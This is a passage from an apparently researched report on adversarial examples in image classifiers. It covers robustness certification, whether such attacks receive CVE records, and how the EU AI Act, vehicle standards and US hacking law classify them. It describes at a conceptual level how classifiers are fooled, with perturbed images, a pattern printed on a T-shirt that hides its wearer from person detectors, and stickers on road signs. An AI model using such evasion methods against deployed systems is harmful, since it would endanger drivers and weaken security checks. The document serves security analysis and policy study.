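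### A contest without epsilon

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. Defenders first publish their code and trained model. Attackers may then submit any image, whether they have altered a photograph, rotated one or simply found an odd one. A panel of people must agree unanimously that the image shows a bird, or that it shows a bicycle. If the model confidently gives the other answer, the defence is broken.

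The model may decline to label suspicious images, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary images. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives 90 days.

These rules follow Goodfellow's argument closely. One error is enough, whatever the model's error rate, because an attacker could repeat it. The rules also make testing slow, since people have to judge every attack image. The practical reason for using *ε* is that an image very close to a labelled one can keep its label without anyone looking at it. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks and expected it to attract defences that would stop those three and little else.

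### Proofs of robustness

A proof that no attack can succeed would end the cycle of defences and new attacks. Certified robustness offers a limited proof, which establishes a radius around a given input within which no perturbation changes the model's label, whatever method the attacker uses.

One way to get such a proof is to trace the whole range of allowed pixel values through every layer of the network and check that no other label can score highest. This is exact but takes a lot of computation, and it restricts how developers can design and train the network. RobustBench lists one model of this type, from 2020. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under the best known attack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that withstand that attack. However, the model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. It would label more inputs correctly than the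 ordinary network on the same list only if more than about 61% of them were attacks.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that wins the most votes. A small perturbation can shift the votes only so much, which gives a radius measured as Euclidean length:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

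Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are cautious estimates of the winner's and runner-up's shares of the votes. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

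Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that such guarantees can mislead the people who rely on them. Their main objection is a paradox they call "detection without distinction". A certificate shows that the label stays the same near this input, but not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. If an attacker pushes a panda picture far enough into the region that the model labels "gibbon", the altered picture can be certified as "gibbon". Researchers rarely notice this because they know the correct labels of their test images, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't have them for incoming images. In an extreme case from the paper, a useless classifier that gives every input the same label, always with a 75% vote, has all its answers certified.

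The radius also applies to only one measure of change. The 0.64 in the example, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by about 3/255. An attacker who may change every value by 8/255, the usual limit on the leaderboard, can go well beyond that radius. The radius is unlikely to cover rotations either. Certificates may also help an attacker by showing where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted people to see them.

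They accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but they worry about "security theater", in which operators trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other safeguards. They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not with cases of operators who made the mistake. The paradox is sound, but it concerns what an operator can learn from one certificate. If the model labels the original picture correctly and the attacker has to stay within the certified radius, the attack fails. This protects against an attacker who receives a picture and may change it only slightly, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example of such an attacker.

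### Systems without an attacker

Goodfellow's argument applies only where somebody wants the model to fail. In software that sorts holiday photographs, practically no inputs are attacks, so the model that does best on ordinary pictures always comes out ahead in the break-even calculation.

Gilmer and colleagues reply that where attackers do exist, robustness has "no clear relationship to security" until someone states what those attackers can do. In his own lecture, Goodfellow describes the game within *ε* as a tool for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem". Evans, a security researcher, likewise wants defences designed around an adversary's goals and capabilities rather than particular attacks.

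Gilmer and colleagues cite a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a model for this kind of work. Spammers were misspelling words that would identify their messages as spam, so the three researchers built a classifier to withstand those misspellings. It could still make errors in the worst case, but it weakened an attack that spammers were actually using.

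## Do adversarial examples count as vulnerabilities in the registers that track them?

Adversarial examples rarely appear in the public registers where organisations that run software learn about many vulnerabilities. In 2020 CERT/CC declared that all neural-network classifiers trained by the usual method are vulnerable. Yet only a handful of records in the main register are classified under this type of weakness, and few of those involve cameras.

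### What a CVE number triggers

The main register is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability in a product. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, leads the programme and has authorised other organisations, many of them software vendors, to assign numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). The register gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

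MITRE also publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. "Buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, while an overflow in particular versions of a web browser would get a CVE number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much that harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

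Giving a flaw a CVE number creates work for the people who have to find and patch it. Spring and colleagues explain that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one. When federal rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners also depend on CVE numbers. If a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, it looks up that version, finds CVE-2017-9788 and recommends an update. This kind of lookup won't find a flaw without a number, such as an incorrect file permission, though it may be just as dangerous.

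### A note about every classifier trained by gradient descent

CERT/CC publishes its own vulnerability notes, which can cover problems that CVE does not. On 19 March 2020 it issued VU#425163, about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss. CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm", so the note applies to any product that contains such a classifier.

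The formal claim concerns a trained network *f* with parameters *θ̂* that gives an input *x* the label *y*. An attacker can find another input *x′* such that

$$\|x'-x\| < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat\theta, x') = y'$$

where *y′* is any other label the attacker wants and *ε* is "some arbitrary" limit.

That wording is loose. If *ε* can be arbitrarily small, the claim is false for many images. The certified network on the RobustBench leaderboard was also trained by gradient descent, and for 32.24% of test images there is a proof that no change within the limit alters the correct label. If the claim means only that some *ε* exists, it holds for practically any classifier with more than one label, including a hand-written one. The plain-language version, that an attacker with some information about the model or its data can fool the model with enough effort, is easier to defend.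 In the cases CERT/CC knew of, the effort ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

Blaming gradient descent for small-perturbation examples is also debatable, since researchers haven't agreed on what causes them. CERT/CC acknowledged that other kinds of machine learning fail too, but limited its note to models trained with gradient descent.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended combining two general measures. Developers would use adversarial training and test their models against known attacks. Operators would practise defence in depth, surrounding the model with other safeguards so that a wrong label does less damage. CERT/CC warned that adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection, and that filtering the input or hiding the gradient fails against an attacker who knows about the defence.

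A vulnerability note normally leads particular vendors to act, but CERT/CC notified no vendors about this one because it describes no particular product. CERT/CC also left the CVSS fields blank, so the note displays a score of 0, which is not a measure of severity. CERT/CC expected severity to vary widely with how the model is used, and its examples range from a wrong transcript of an audio clip to a car that changes lanes because of stickers on the road.

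### If learning algorithms had CVE numbers

The note has no CVE number. Later in 2020, Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the note, examined what would happen if it were assigned one. They distinguish four levels at which a flaw can occur.

| Level | Where the flaw is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | How someone has set up one system | An administrator lets every user overwrite system programs |
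| Implementation | The code that a vendor distributes | A buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library |
| Protocol | The agreed rules that many products follow | A flaw in TLS, which encrypts web traffic |
| Algorithm | A mathematical procedure that protocols and products use | Collisions in the MD5 hash function |

Most CVE numbers are assigned to flaws in implementations. Products built on a flawed protocol or algorithm inherit the flaw, although a particular product may have a workaround.

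MD5 is the precedent for giving a CVE number to a weakness in an algorithm. A hash function such as MD5 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and software compares fingerprints to check that nobody has swapped the file. Researchers learned to construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, which defeats the check. This weakness is listed as CVE-2004-2761, even though programs that calculated MD5 correctly were working as specified.

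The comparison between MD5 and gradient descent fails in two ways. A standards body maintains the MD5 specification and can act as its "vendor", but nobody owns gradient descent. Developers could also replace MD5 with a stronger hash function, whereas Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent.

They then applied the CVE rules of the time. Under one rule, a CNA should recognise a vulnerability if an issue violates a product's security policy, and they suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy for a classifier. Another rule requires a single shared number if there is no secure way to use a piece of functionality. They concluded that the note deserved a CVE number under a literal reading of the rules.

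Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless thought it belonged in a catalogue of weaknesses such as CWE. They were concerned that the algorithm has no owner and that some trained models are more exposed to an attacker's input than others. Many organisations also have to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, and the only known fix in this case was defence in depth. The paper does not resolve the disagreement.

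Adversarial examples were also hard to score, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case and an algorithm has no obvious limit on where people might use it. Spring and colleagues assumed an automated network attack that requires no login or user action. They also assumed that the wrong label affects the larger system around the model, which could be a car that may crash. These assumptions give the maximum score of 10.0, even with no loss of confidential data. They suspected that the problem was with CVSS itself, which also works poorly for medical devices and industrial controls.

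A number for the algorithm might also have little practical effect. No list shows which products use which learning algorithms, and vendors might refuse to reveal theirs as a trade secret, so scanners could not tell which products were affected. An operator who did know that a product was affected would still have no patch to install, but could reconsider whether the product was worth the risk. Machine-learning researchers usually publish attacks without warning anyone first, so a number could appear before any vendor had heard of the problem.

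### If individual models had them

The second thought experiment assigns numbers to trained models instead. A trained model is more like a product, because people download particular versions and use them for years. Spring and colleagues use the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from two widely used person detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2.

Advice can be more specific at this level. An operator of a person detector could add infrared cameras, which would force an attacker to produce a pattern of heat, or could require people on the site to wear a uniform. But both detectors exist in many versions and copies, and someone would have to decide which of them share a CVE number. Since no known defence stops an attacker who has studied it, almost every released model would have an open CVE entry. Researchers might respond by sharing fewer models.

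They estimated that this would add at most several hundred CVE numbers a year, a manageable volume compared with the roughly 20,000 assigned in 2019. They also noticed that CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID login, may already be such a case. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models" but didn't publish details.

### A type of weakness with few recorded cases

CWE has had an entry for the problem since March 2018. MITRE's *CWE-1039* covers products that use machine learning or another automated method to recognise images, sound or other complex inputs. A product has this weakness if it doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has "modified or constructed" to make it recognise the wrong thing. The entry uses the broad sense of adversarial example, which sets no limit *ε*.

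The extended description adds that a misclassification can introduce a vulnerability when the product uses the classification for security-critical decisions. This condition agrees with the policy-based view of vulnerabilities. MITRE's example is an attacker who changes road signs or lane markings so that an autonomous vehicle does something dangerous.

MITRE rewrote much of the entry in April 2025, but some of its current advice is weak. The entry recommends defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, and input transformations, which CERT/CC had warned do not stop an informed attacker. It also recommends adversarial training and a fallback to a person when the model is unusually uncertain. The fallback could help even if the model remains easy to fool, but only if the attack leaves the model uncertain, which attackers can often avoid.

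In April 2026 MITRE added the entry's only real-world example, a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login. Microsoft itself assigned this weakness type to the flaw in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-26644* record. The flaw scores 5.1, or "medium", in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A sensible score was possible because the product was known. The attacker has to be at or on the device, so the worst case is much narrower than the imagined one that scored 10.0.

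A tracker's page for *CWE-1039* lists two other CVE records, neither for a vision system. One concerns Snort, a Cisco engine that inspects network traffic, and the other concerns Aidex, an application in which a logged-in user could obtain other people's credentials. The GCVE database lists six entries under *CWE-1039*, though some may be duplicates from different sources.

The count is low partly because of how MITRE classifies CWE-1039. The entry is abstract and has no more specific entries beneath it, so MITRE allows analysts to use it only after a careful search for the original mistake. When a classifier is misled, what that mistake was may still be an open research question.

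### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, written by security staff at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that models shouldn't receive CVE numbers at all. NVIDIA has an interest in this position because it also releases models and would have to answer CVE reports about them. The paper describes susceptibility to adversarial inputs as a statistical property of models. It argues that a fooled model has applied its parameters as trained, and that the failure lies in an application that doesn't detect or limit hostile queries.

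They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed the text to it. The comparison helps show who is responsible, but it makes the problem seem easier to fix than it is. Web developers can reliably keep typed text separate from commands, but application developers have no equally reliable way to tell an adversarial image from an ordinary one, and attackers have beaten many detectors built to do this.

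To decide whether a model should get a CVE number, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is unique to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. It makes an exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because the altered file is a distinct object that people can track.

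The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) support these criteria only in part. The rules exclude behaviour with no security impact, so a general image classifier that mislabels a panda wouldn't qualify. But the program's definition of a vulnerability, like CERT/CC's, covers violations of a security policy, which NVIDIA's summary of the definition leaves out. Software that performs its intended function can still qualify, as insecure default settings do and MD5 did. A face recognition model meant to tell people apart also fails at that purpose when it accepts a stranger, even if its calculations are correct.

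The uniqueness criterion has less support. Under the rules, a CNA should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, and must use one shared number for a flaw in functionality that nobody can use securely. If there is a secure way to use the functionality, each known vulnerable product that uses it must get its own number. NVIDIA's view that applications can control the risk implies that a secure way exists. Applying the rules on that view would produce many more CVE records for applications that contain classifiers, but this has not happened.

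NVIDIA's point about usefulness is stronger. A record that a model is susceptible to adversarial examples, like all other models, gives an operator nothing to act on, which Spring and colleagues had also found. But a vendor can sometimes improve the model itself, as Apple did with Face ID, and users can then use the CVE number to identify which version to install. The Face ID CVE was assigned to the product, although the fix was made in the model.

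Other CVE rules limit what can count, whichever component is at fault. CNAs should not treat evading a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A filter that misses a forbidden picture may therefore have a vulnerability by CERT/CC's definition and still not get a CVE number. Physical attacks count only if a security feature, a supported claim or a policy defends the product against them. Face login should pass this test because its purpose is to reject the wrong face. Road-sign recognition might not, if a CNA regards a sticker on a sign as a physical attack and the manufacturer has promised nothing about altered signs.

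Vendors also influence the count directly, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor itself, gets the first chance to assign a number. OpenAI acts as a CNA for its own products. Under its policy (OpenAI, 2025), it excludes problems with model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, which users cannot patch. An image that fools a vision model hosted by OpenAI would probably be excluded on both grounds.

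### Counting the records

The largest count comes from *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop. Maugeri built a system of AI agents that sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One component proposed a category for each record and another criticised the proposal. The categories were flaws unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain (the software and other components that AI products depend on), and "Adversarial AI". The system then matched the adversarial cases to the attack types in NIST's 2025 terminology.

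About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records and adversarial flaws 0.52%, or about 670. NIST's terminology also covers poisoned training data and attacks on chatbots, so most of these 670 records may not involve adversarial examples, let alone images. Because the share is so low, small sorting errors also matter. If the system wrongly marked one in 400 ordinary records as adversarial, those errors would account for about 315 of the 670. Maugeri found that such disclosures had increased since 2024 but some of NIST's categories had few records.

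Much of what developers discuss never appears in the register. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained text classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. Fewer than 0.1% had CVE numbers. Many discussions may concern the same flaw or no real flaw, so this doesn't mean the register is missing 99.9% of vulnerabilities.

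Specialised registers haven't filled the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database, run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had 40 public vulnerability entries from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Companies' own reporting rules are somewhat more likely than the registers to cover adversarial examples. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 48 of them (18%) mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities. Of those 48, 80% included adversarial examples in scope, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. A vendor may therefore accept a researcher's report of an adversarial example, and even pay for it, without any public record being created.

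### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate process with a wider scope. It defines a flaw as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope of the model's design. For example, bias against a group of people could be a flaw even if no attacker could exploit it.

Everyone expects models to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to the vendor, who may simply add the email to the training data. A report of an easy method for getting any email past the filter is valuable. Registers have handled such methods inconsistently. A weakness in Proofpoint's email protection, which let attackers build a copy of its model from the scores it returned, got a CVE number, while a method for evading Cylance's malware detector got only a CERT/CC note.

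Under the proposal, a developer publishes what a model is and is not for. Someone who finds a flaw submits evidence, and an automated system tries to reproduce it. An independent panel settles disputes. The stated scope can expand to cover common uses the developer did not foresee. Without that provision, a developer could rule out most reports by describing the model's purpose narrowly.

It is less clear how adversarial examples would fare under the proposal. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade, so a vendor could say that a model's errors on altered images are expected. Cattell and colleagues themselves describe adversarial examples as often low priority and say that simple steps such as JPEG compression can defeat them. That may hold against an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, but CERT/CC's warning about filtered inputs applies to one who does. The proposal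 would be more useful for a successful attack on a named product, because the panel could compare the result with what the vendor had promised.

### The CVE Program's position in 2026

The CVE Program has been trying to decide which AI problems should get CVE numbers. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, heard in January 2025 that its AI Working Group had surveyed members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, which focused on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view.

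In 2026 a more urgent problem was the number of vulnerabilities that AI finds in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, and some participants described a tenfold increase in reports. Speakers stressed that a CVE number identifies a vulnerability, not how urgently it needs fixing. So giving a CVE number to a hard-to-fix weakness in a model need not mean that anyone must patch it, although many organisations' rules still require a patch. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

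The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. The trial is about using AI to find vulnerabilities, but it includes a test that would also suit adversarial examples. Participants must consider whether the product is likely to be installed in a way that exposes the flaw to untrusted input, and must not assign a number if such an installation is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance.

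## Which label do laws and technical standards use?

The European Union's AI Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The article that does this also contains a separate robustness duty, and legal scholars disagree about whether that duty covers attacks too. NIST's guidance also distinguishes cybersecurity from robustness but treats them as overlapping. When a sticker makes a car misread a road sign, the applicable car standard depends on who put the sticker there and why. US computer-crime law doesn't clearly cover people who fool a classifier without breaking into a system.

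### Two paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15 of the Act applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products, as well as systems for listed purposes such as law enforcement. Providers, the companies that market these systems under their own name, must ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table compares the paragraphs on robustness and cybersecurity, taken from the European Commission's online copy, *Article 15*.

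| | Robustness (paragraph 4) | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must withstand | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment | Attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities |
| How well | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks |
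| Kinds of measure | Technical and organisational, such as backup or fail-safe plans | Technical, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
| Specific problems | Feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Poisoned data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws |

The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is the broad sense of the term, which covers the cropped boxing match as well as the altered panda. Providers need measures against such inputs only "where appropriate", and the article sets no minimum score.

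Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't mention cybersecurity by name, although robust accuracy is a measure of resistance to inputs that the Act covers under cybersecurity.

Some vision products are outside Article 15. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk purposes, includes systems that identify people at a distance, for example in a crowd. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face login on a phone. The phone instead falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. For products that fall under both laws, the recitals quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) say that the provider may show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those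 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Does the robustness duty cover attacks?

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act's robustness requirement as covering unintentional causes of failure and its cybersecurity requirement as covering deliberate ones. On this reading, what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness falls mostly under the cybersecurity requirement, and legal robustness covers only resistance to unintentional changes such as noise or a new camera.

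The drafting history supports them. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines that put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission white paper still listed it under robustness and accuracy. The Act's first draft, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. The older label remains in recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, under which systems should have "technical robustness" against attempts to alter their use or performance.

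Other papers use the terms differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people try to subvert its safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also includes adversarial attacks under technical robustness, along with data drift and broken components. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attacks as separate sources of risk.

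Paragraph 5 names adversarial examples, which supports Nolte and colleagues' view of where they belong, but this doesn't show that paragraph 4 excludes them. Paragraph 4 covers inconsistencies in a system's environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons", and doesn't require the cause to be accidental, so an altered picture could fall under both duties. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act still doesn't specify robustness well enough.

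The choice of label could affect how much a provider has to do. Nolte and colleagues think the robustness duty is slightly stricter, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. This explanation is plausible for a software fault but less so for fog or a dirty sign, which a provider controls no better than an attacker's sticker. Only the robustness paragraph mentions organisational measures, such as having staff check decisions, though organisations that use high-risk systems have similar duties elsewhere in the Act.

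The intention-based split also does not match older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" more broadly than the AI Act does, covering any event that could harm a network or information system, whether or not anyone intended it. Yet a certificate under the 2019 law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act, to the extent that it covers the same requirements.

Paragraph 5 also uses the term "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining it. Nolte and colleagues propose a test, which is to imagine replacing the model with hand-written rules and ask whether the vulnerability would disappear. A perturbation computed from a network's gradient would probably count as AI-specific under this test, since it exploits what that network has learned. A bag over a stop sign would not, because it hides the sign from any detector. Many attacks fall between these two cases because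 people can also fool hand-written classifiers, so the answer depends on which rules one imagines.

Whichever duty applies, it applies to the whole system. A system whose classifier has low robust accuracy may still comply if other components catch the errors, but a robust classifier doesn't make up for an insecure camera connection. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers have to assess each component separately and then combine the results, but there is no agreed method for combining them.

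### Standards that are still being written

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the Commission's request and have assigned cybersecurity and robustness to different working groups.

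The cybersecurity group is further ahead. CEN and CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and is meant to support Article 15(5). Its chapter on adversarial attacks has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them. "Control" means limiting the consequences of an attack, which is close to the defence in depth that CERT/CC recommended in 2020. Another chapter covers adversarial testing, including what the tester should assume the attacker knows.

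The draft accepts that nobody can remove every risk and offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a type of system, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This is realistic, given how many published defences have failed, but it means two providers could follow the standard and achieve very different robust accuracy.

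The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, requiring "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". Its scope clause repeats the Act's broad wording, so the draft contains both the narrow and the broad sense. The chapter on attacks also covers "model evasion", which the draft defines by what the attacker achieves, with no limit on the size of the change, so a tester could still include large, visible changes. A tester who relies only on the definition of adversarial example might run only small-perturbation attacks, for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real attacker.

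In Germany, the public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that a draft that does well at the enquiry stage may skip the usual formal vote. Any comments are then left for the next version, so a disputed definition could remain unchanged in the first edition.

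DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records a May 2025 plan for a joint part on accuracy and robustness within a larger standard, EN 18229. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed only parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. Work on robustness started again on 4 August 2026 as a separate Part 5, according to a newer DIN project page. For now, providers can consult a draft on handling adversarial images, but the standard that would cover conditions such as fog is only a registered project.

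Delays to the standards led to changes in the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published as of October 2026.

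*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites the late standards as one reason for the heavy burden on providers. It postpones the high-risk duties, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A face recognition system sold to a shop in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without coming under Article 15.

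### NIST and ENISA

The US has no equivalent of Article 15, but NIST publishes voluntary guidance that many companies use. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is "valid and reliable", which includes robustness. NIST takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. Another characteristic is "secure and resilient", under which the framework lists adversarial examples as a common security concern, along with data poisoning and model theft.

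NIST's framework separates robustness from security less strictly than the EU does. NIST notes that resilience is related to robustness and extends to unexpected or adversarial use of a model. An attack can also count as one of the "variety of circumstances" in which a robust system keeps working, so an organisation using the framework may treat the same failure as a robustness problem or a security problem. The framework is voluntary, so this choice doesn't change any legal duty.

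NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a security document that classifies attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks, which violate a system's integrity by making its output wrong. But the taxonomy, like the European draft, defines these examples narrowly as inputs with minimal perturbations, and it calls resistance to them robustness.

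ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, described a narrow and a broad sense of AI cybersecurity in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023). In the narrow sense, it means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes against attacks. The broad sense adds features that make the system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An adversarial example falls within both senses if a wrong classification counts as damage to integrity, while ordinary sensitivity to fog falls only within the broad one.

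### A sticker on a road sign

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes a car's camera system read it as a speed limit sign. Every component works as its designers intended, and the software has no coding error. Two international standards for road vehicles could apply.

ISO 21448 (2022) deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or a component doesn't perform well enough. A typical case is a camera system that misreads an unusual sign. But the scope clause excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

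ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their components and interfaces. The camera and the software that interprets its pictures are part of the vehicle, although a road sign is not. The standard's test is whether someone could compromise a property of an asset, such as the integrity of the car's reading of a sign, and cause damage that way, even without breaking into a network.

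The scope clauses therefore divide the case by intention. If a teenager puts a band's sticker on the sign and the car misreads the sign, the failure falls under ISO 21448. If someone designs a sticker to fool the car, even one that looks the same to the camera, it is a cybersecurity threat, which ISO 21448 excludes and ISO/SAE 21434 can cover.

Under ISO 21448, engineers treat a sticker on a road sign as a possible triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour. They have to look for such conditions, judge the risk against acceptance criteria they have set, and change the design if the risk is too high, for example by comparing the camera's reading with a map. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring cars on the road. The analysis depends heavily on how often signs are dirty, faded or covered with stickers.

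ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which they describe the harm, rate its severity, trace the paths an attacker could take and estimate how feasible each one is. One permitted method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. A subtle sticker that works only on one model may get a low feasibility rating, and the company may accept the risk if it records why.

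Neither standard sets a minimum robust accuracy for the sign reader. A map check could help under both, so the work may overlap even though the standards separate it. The safety and security teams may each assume the other has dealt with altered signs. A company can avoid this if both teams share a list of the signs its cars misread and leave the question of intent until later.

Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, so it doesn't determine which label applies to cars. The AI Act groups vehicles with other products that have their own approval laws, and requires the Commission only to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, and has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. Carmakers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 to show that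 they comply. The legal basis for treating the designed sticker as a cybersecurity matter is therefore stronger than the basis for any other label.

### Is fooling a classifier hacking?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One part punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Another applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system.

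The person with the sticker hasn't accessed the car's computer in any ordinary sense, so the second part fits better. Even so, it is unclear whether a sticker "transmits" information to a passing camera, or whether a system's integrity is impaired when its software runs exactly as written. NVIDIA argues against giving models CVE numbers on the grounds that a fooled model has applied its parameters as trained, and the same argument would help a defendant here.

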